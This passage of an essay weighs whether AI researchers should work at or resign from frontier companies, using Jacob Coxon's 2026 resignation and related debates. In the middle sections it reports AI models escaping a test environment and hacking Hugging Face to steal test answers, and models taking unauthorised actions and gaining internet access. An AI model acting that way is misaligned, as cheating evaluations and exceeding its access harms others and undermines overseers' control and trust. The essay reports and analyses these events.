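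Since much depends on the company, 80,000 Hours advises applicants to judge it by actions that require sacrifice rather than by its statements or its employees' opinions. It also suggests keeping friends and savings outside the company and being ready to resign. It sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work, even if someone else would do it anyway.

For Ines, this advice favors working on the company's safety team over working on pretraining, but not necessarily over joining the outside institute, which carries less risk of harm. 80,000 Hours says such institutes have multiplied, so she may have several to choose from.

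### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

A company faces the same question as an applicant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. In an essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely. If the company ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, “we would stop”. Carlsmith agrees only in part, because he thinks nobody yet has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

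Amodei's first reason resembles Rotblat's for joining the bomb project. But Rotblat thought that an Allied bomb might deter Hitler merely by existing, whereas the existence of a safe AI model does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Its developer has to use its lead for something that does, such as setting standards, finding safety methods that rivals adopt, or persuading governments to act. The developer's presence in the race may also encourage its rivals. In Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the commentator Liron Shapira says that Anthropic building AI makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it.

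One reply is that Anthropic should act as it wants every company to act, and stop racing. Carlsmith answers that some competitors intend to continue regardless of what others do, so Anthropic's example would not influence them. This is probably true of some, but others may be more open to an agreement. In September 2026, OpenAI representatives said they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development (Associated Press, *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). The argument for racing responsibly is therefore strongest if Anthropic also does everything it can to end the race.

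On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that begins "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to the center's *AISN #86*, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. They accuse Anthropic of cultivating a responsible image while it races towards superintelligence, weakens its safety commitments and lobbies for regulation that suits it. The organisers object most to its work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic has warned that this might make it harder for people to keep control, but has also told investors that its faster development strengthens its lead.

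According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signatories include both people who want AI to slow down and people who want it to speed up, and one of them co-founded xAI, a competitor. Their number is therefore weak evidence about whether a researcher should join. The specific charges are more useful, and the public record clearly supports one of them. In February 2026, three months after Carlsmith joined, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says this broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Carlsmith had already written in a note that companies' freedom to revise such policies showed how little one could rely on them.

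Amodei answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, by citing Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 and for export controls, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its delay of a powerful model. Mowshowitz, who describes the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these actions were expensive but thinks circumstances forced some of them on the company. Soon after the share sale, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic therefore does sometimes give up money for safety, but a six-week delay is far short of stopping, and since February the company's own policy has no longer required it to do more.

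The Center for AI Safety adds that Anthropic's leaders now provide most of the money for AI safety work outside the company, which discourages people from criticising it. If so, Ines should ask who pays for the outside institute before assuming she would be independent there.

### What safety staff have achieved so far

In its October 2026 *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed, as a best guess, with Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report “far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment” and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led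 METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

If METR is right, Claude's limited abilities were protecting people more than the safety staff were. Pretraining researchers remove that protection as they make models more capable, which strengthens the reason not to join them. Safety staff may still achieve a lot, because some of their work prepares for models that do not exist yet, and a company with weak monitoring has more use for another good safety researcher than one that already monitors its models well. But Ines could not treat the low risk in July 2026 as proof that a safety team succeeds. If she joined one, she would be trying to improve the safeguards while her colleagues in pretraining made any failure of those safeguards more dangerous.

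## Leaving a frontier company: Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026

Jacob Coxon did pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and said he was leaving the industry. Many of the best-known researchers to leave frontier companies with public warnings had worked on safety, according to TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. Coxon, by contrast, had helped build the capabilities he feared, so by resigning he was refusing to advance them further.

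### Why Coxon left

Coxon, who is 27 and British, studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in 2023 through a residency for people new to AI. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that a friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world. He stayed, partly because he assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if the world needed one. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, according to CTV News.

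Coxon told TIME he had concluded that AI was speeding up and was not under control. No single breakthrough made him resign. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Coxon said this made it seem plausible that AI could escape human control. Like Rotblat, he had joined on an assumption about what other people would do, and he left when he stopped believing it.

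*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints Coxon's statement. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought that a private company should not start such a gamble, and that only extraordinary confidence that no better course existed would justify rushing to solve alignment. He did not share that confidence. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more achievable, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

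Coxon ended by asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because “it's happening anyway” or call for different conditions. Williams thought George could decline the laboratory job even if his refusal made things worse. Coxon instead denies that the outcome is settled, because the researchers who say the race will go on regardless are among those who could help stop it. His argument is strong only if many researchers act on it.

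Coxon also had a reason to leave that would apply even if Anthropic could replace him the next day. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying that his first thought was “I can't be part of this anymore”.

Coxon gave up a lot of money by resigning, though less than the phrase "gave up his equity" suggests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, so he would lose more money if his warning reduced that company's value. It is therefore hard to dismiss the warning as marketing. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company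 under pressure to race has to cut corners.

### Hubinger, who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He added that current models did not pose this threat. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

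Coxon and Hubinger both knew the argument that a company that stops alone hands the lead to whoever worries least. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* presents Coxon as deciding that this argument was not a good enough reason to keep working, and Hubinger as deciding that it was.

But Coxon's work made Anthropic's models more capable, while Hubinger looks for ways its safety training could fail. Carlsmith's formula counts the good of a person's own work separately, so someone who thinks Anthropic is harmful overall could consistently advise Coxon to leave and Hubinger to stay.

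A closer comparison for Coxon is with colleagues who shared his fears but kept training models. He told TIME that he had discussed his decision with many of them and that they broadly agreed about the risks. They had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. This is a reasonable policy for a safety researcher, but for someone in pretraining it is close to the older chemist's argument, because even careful pretraining work mainly produces a stronger model.

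Hubinger's position has its own difficulty. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation. If an engineer said that a bridge had a one in ten chance of killing everyone who used it and then went back to helping the firm build it, people would ask why he still worked there. Hubinger can answer that he is trying to prevent the collapse and that the firm would build the bridge without him, but that is a good answer only if his work can change what the firm does.

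Hubinger has at least not helped to hide the danger. Carlsmith worried that his own presence at Anthropic would lead people to trust the company too much, but Hubinger told the public that his employer has no adequate plan. People are more likely to believe this from someone whose job is to find one. The task force psychologists, by contrast, reassured the public about interrogations.

### People who left safety work

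In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a public letter warning that “the world is in peril”. He gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. His statement resembles Williams's concern with integrity, but it gives other people little guidance because they cannot tell which actions he meant.

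Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, about two weeks before Coxon resigned. He had competed beside Coxon in the British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Benton went to METR, and later wrote that companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that “we may not survive this”. He can still study the dangers of frontier systems without working for a company that builds them, as Ines could if the outside institute hired her.

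Alex Turner, who had also worked on safety, left Google DeepMind after the company's deal with the Pentagon. He later wrote that Coxon was right about what researchers believe, and that thinking about how to prevent such a catastrophe had been his “day job”. If he left because of the Pentagon deal, he was objecting to a particular customer and what it might do with the models. Miller's principle about providing the means to do harm fits that objection better than a general rule against capabilities work does, because under Miller's principle it matters who will receive the means.

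| Person | Work at the company | What he did | What he refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Pretraining at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Left the industry and warned the public | Making models more capable |
| Sharma | Safeguards research at Anthropic | Left with a public letter | Safety work there, for reasons he did not specify |
| Benton | Safety research at Anthropic | Moved to METR | Working for a frontier company |
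| Turner | Safety research at Google DeepMind | Left after the Pentagon deal | Possibly, working for a company with that customer |
| Hubinger | Alignment research at Anthropic | Stayed and confirmed the danger | Nothing |

The negative duty supports Coxon's departure most directly. It supports a safety researcher's departure only if her work adds to capabilities, makes the company look safer than it is, or makes her complicit in a project she thinks is wrong. Even then, more may be lost when she leaves, because the safety work she gives up might have reduced the danger. Benton largely avoided that loss by continuing safety work elsewhere.

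### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation goes wrong. They can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. Managers take complaints more seriously when they believe the person complaining might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and then few critics remain.

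Staff at the frontier companies had spoken out in large numbers that summer, publishing a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. It says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools “needed to deliberately pace the frontier”.

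Reports give different numbers of signatures because people kept signing for days. GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day later, Notebookcheck found 1,293 on 30 July, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. Mowshowitz also quotes an early tally, based on LinkedIn's employee counts, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

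The signatories included Coxon, Hubinger, Carlsmith and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At least five signatories listed their job as pretraining at OpenAI. Another OpenAI employee, Geoff Penington, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder to find.

The letter was a mild protest. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that it did not ask any company to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Employees who sign a letter their employer helped write risk little and put little pressure on the employer.

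Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, thought the letter played down the danger. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares replied that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge was fairly likely or almost certain to collapse, nobody would let its engineers begin by praising the commute. Mowshowitz partly agreed, but thought vaguer wording was needed to get so many senior people to sign.

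Moderation probably suited the letter's purpose. No company can stop the race alone, and a letter to the government is more likely to lead to an agreement if the companies support it. But the letter gave signatories no way to influence what their own employers did in the meantime. If several hundred researchers had pledged to resign unless certain conditions were met, they would have backed their appeal with a threat, and executives could not have satisfied them just by adding their own names.

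The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff comes closer to this. The Irish Times reports that Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. The coalition aims to help workers “hold a company to its safety commitments” together. Mishkin told AI workers that they might be asking whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. That advice helps someone like Ines only if she has leverage and is prepared to use it, and a new recruit on a pretraining team has very little by herself.

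Coxon first complained by signing the letter, then resigned six weeks later. His resignation was also a complaint. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory kept him from explaining why, so his departure did not serve as one.

### What followed, and what was already happening

Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, and The Irish Times describes a flurry of messages and meetings among AI researchers. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. That week Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay in which he wrote that companies “must slow the pace” at which they improve their models' capabilities. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

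It is tempting to credit all this to the resignation, but a good deal of it had begun earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 29 July | Altman says he has discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning |
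| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a much more powerful model |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 24 November | Axios reports that many staff think the strongest models unsafe to release |

Coxon did not prompt the August pause, which came before he resigned. Nolan attributes the companies' pauses before his resignation partly to the July letter, and the companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it began its longer pause in September because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The public alarm that month may have made it easier for executives to stop, but they would have had good reason to stop anyway. OpenAI later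 resumed frontier training with no live internet access and a system that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

Coxon has the best claim to some credit for Amodei's essay. The July letter, which Amodei had signed, only asked for the means to slow down later. In September, four days after Coxon, one of his own researchers, accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Amodei wrote that companies had to slow down. He also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed with him. But Amodei may already have been working on the essay, and the Hugging Face attack and the speed of recent progress gave him reasons to change his mind even without Coxon's resignation.

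In Washington, the resignation mainly increased attention. Congressman Josh Gottheimer had backed the July letter on 4 August (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). After Coxon's post, Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, from opposite ends of politics, called for investigations, and Congressman Ro Khanna called the episode a wake-up call. President Trump, however, said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

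The journalist Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's warning spread when so many similar ones had not. The July incidents, the immediate agreement of people still at Anthropic, and a network of safety organisations all helped. Hindustan Times reports that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from members of that community, who quickly amplified his statement. Some supporters of rapid AI development regard his exit as part of a coordinated plot for regulation, but asking friends how to announce a decision is hardly a plot. Still, other people deserve some of the credit for how far the announcement spread.

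The response to his resignation surprised Coxon himself, and other researchers should not expect the same result. If one public resignation in fifty attracts this much attention, a researcher deciding whether to resign should expect, on average, about a fiftieth of the benefit, plus whatever a quieter warning achieves.

According to the Axios report of 24 November, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, many employees at the two companies no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Their fears came from what they had seen the models do, so Coxon's resignation can explain at most why more of them were willing to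 talk.

The staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and the Hugging Face attack supports this. One of the two models in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. Ines therefore could not take the pretraining job on the assumption that a safety team would catch any danger before release. A model may do harm during testing, after the pretraining researchers have finished their part.

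### Whether he met one duty or both

Coxon met the negative duty from 8 September onwards by leaving. His resignation did not undo his three years of pretraining work, which he told TIME he definitely regretted, though he thought the danger was easier to see in hindsight. The models he helped to build remain in use or have contributed to later ones. Like Lichtenberg's bystander who pushed the child into the water, he therefore has an extra reason to help prevent the harm.

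Coxon says he first decided only to leave, and then realised that his resignation could be useful. Going quietly back to commodity trading, which he had tried before OpenAI, would have met the negative duty not to advance dangerous capabilities just as well. His warning was a separate act that served the positive duty to contribute to safety, and it is the part that might reduce the danger.

Some people doubt that Coxon's warning helped. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that posts like his leave the public unsettled, anxious and unsure what to do next. Ordinary readers might well feel that way, but Coxon did tell those with power what he wanted, which was for companies to agree, at a minimum, not to accelerate the use of powerful internal models to build their successors. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, admired his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.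 If Huang is right about the danger, the warning did some harm by frightening people for nothing. On Hubinger's estimate, even a slight reduction in the risk would outweigh the public's fear.

Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower", because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private. De George's conditions for whistleblowing apply to accusations against an employer. Coxon was mostly reporting an opinion that Anthropic's leaders hold, so he needed no special justification for repeating it. If the conditions did apply, they probably would not have required him to speak, since he had no documents to convince an impartial observer and little reason to expect success. They would have permitted him to speak only if he had first tried the channels inside the company.

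Leaving also made the warning more believable. Coxon acknowledged in his statement that people ask why researchers who believe such things are still building AI. If he had posted the same statement and kept his job, he would have had to answer that question about himself. A pretraining researcher can't reply, as Hubinger can, that he works on safety. So people who do capabilities work may have to refuse it in order to warn the public effectively, and the two duties would then favor the same choice.

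The two duties could still have required different choices. Coxon might have moved to Anthropic's safety team, where he would have kept his access to its models and his colleagues' respect. Whether that would have done more good than resigning depends on how useful he would have been there. He was a specialist in pretraining, and a former colleague at OpenAI described him as a “normal researcher” who had not been especially vocal about safety. After he resigned, he told TIME that he hoped to help people understand what the world would look like, as the AI Futures Project does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded that forecasting group. Coxon was not yet sure what form his own work would take, which Kant would allow, since he had adopted the end and left open how much to do for it.

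### What a company loses when cautious people leave

Hirschman's worry about easy exit applies strongly to frontier companies, because a worried researcher there can find other work. Signing the July letter can serve as a rough measure of caution. In the early tally, 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees had signed. If half of the signers left and the company replaced them with people of whom one in ten would have signed, the number of cautious employees would fall from 546 to about 300, or 5.4% of the staff. There would then be fewer people likely to object when a product team wanted to skip a test.

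How much this matters depends on the jobs they leave. A cautious person in pretraining may notice a dangerous ability early, refuse to hide it, or join colleagues in demanding a pause. But every week she waits for such a chance, she also helps make the next model more capable. If she rarely influences decisions, her caution does not outweigh that contribution. The case for staying is stronger for someone like Hubinger, whose job includes being cautious, and for anyone with the authority to stop a training run.

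People who leave a company can also still help the field. Benton took his knowledge to METR, which reviews Anthropic's claims about its own safety, and outsiders who know how a company works can ask it better questions. But outsiders may see less than employees do, and if most cautious people worked outside the companies, they would depend on those companies for evidence.

Hirschman also saw a danger for those who stay. When an organisation produces something that harms everyone, a member who leaves is still exposed to the harm, so she may feel she has to remain to prevent the worst. This feeling grows as things get worse, so she can be most reluctant to leave when she has most reason to. A safety researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% could conclude that the company badly needs her, and that it would need her even more if the chance rose to 30%.

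This reasoning can be correct, because a safety researcher's work is worth more when the danger is greater, if the company acts on her findings. To avoid the trap, she should base her decision to stay on whether the company acts on her findings, since the size of the danger will always seem like a reason to stay. If Ines joined the safety team, she could record each time its findings changed a training run or a release, and decide in advance how long she would stay if that never happened.
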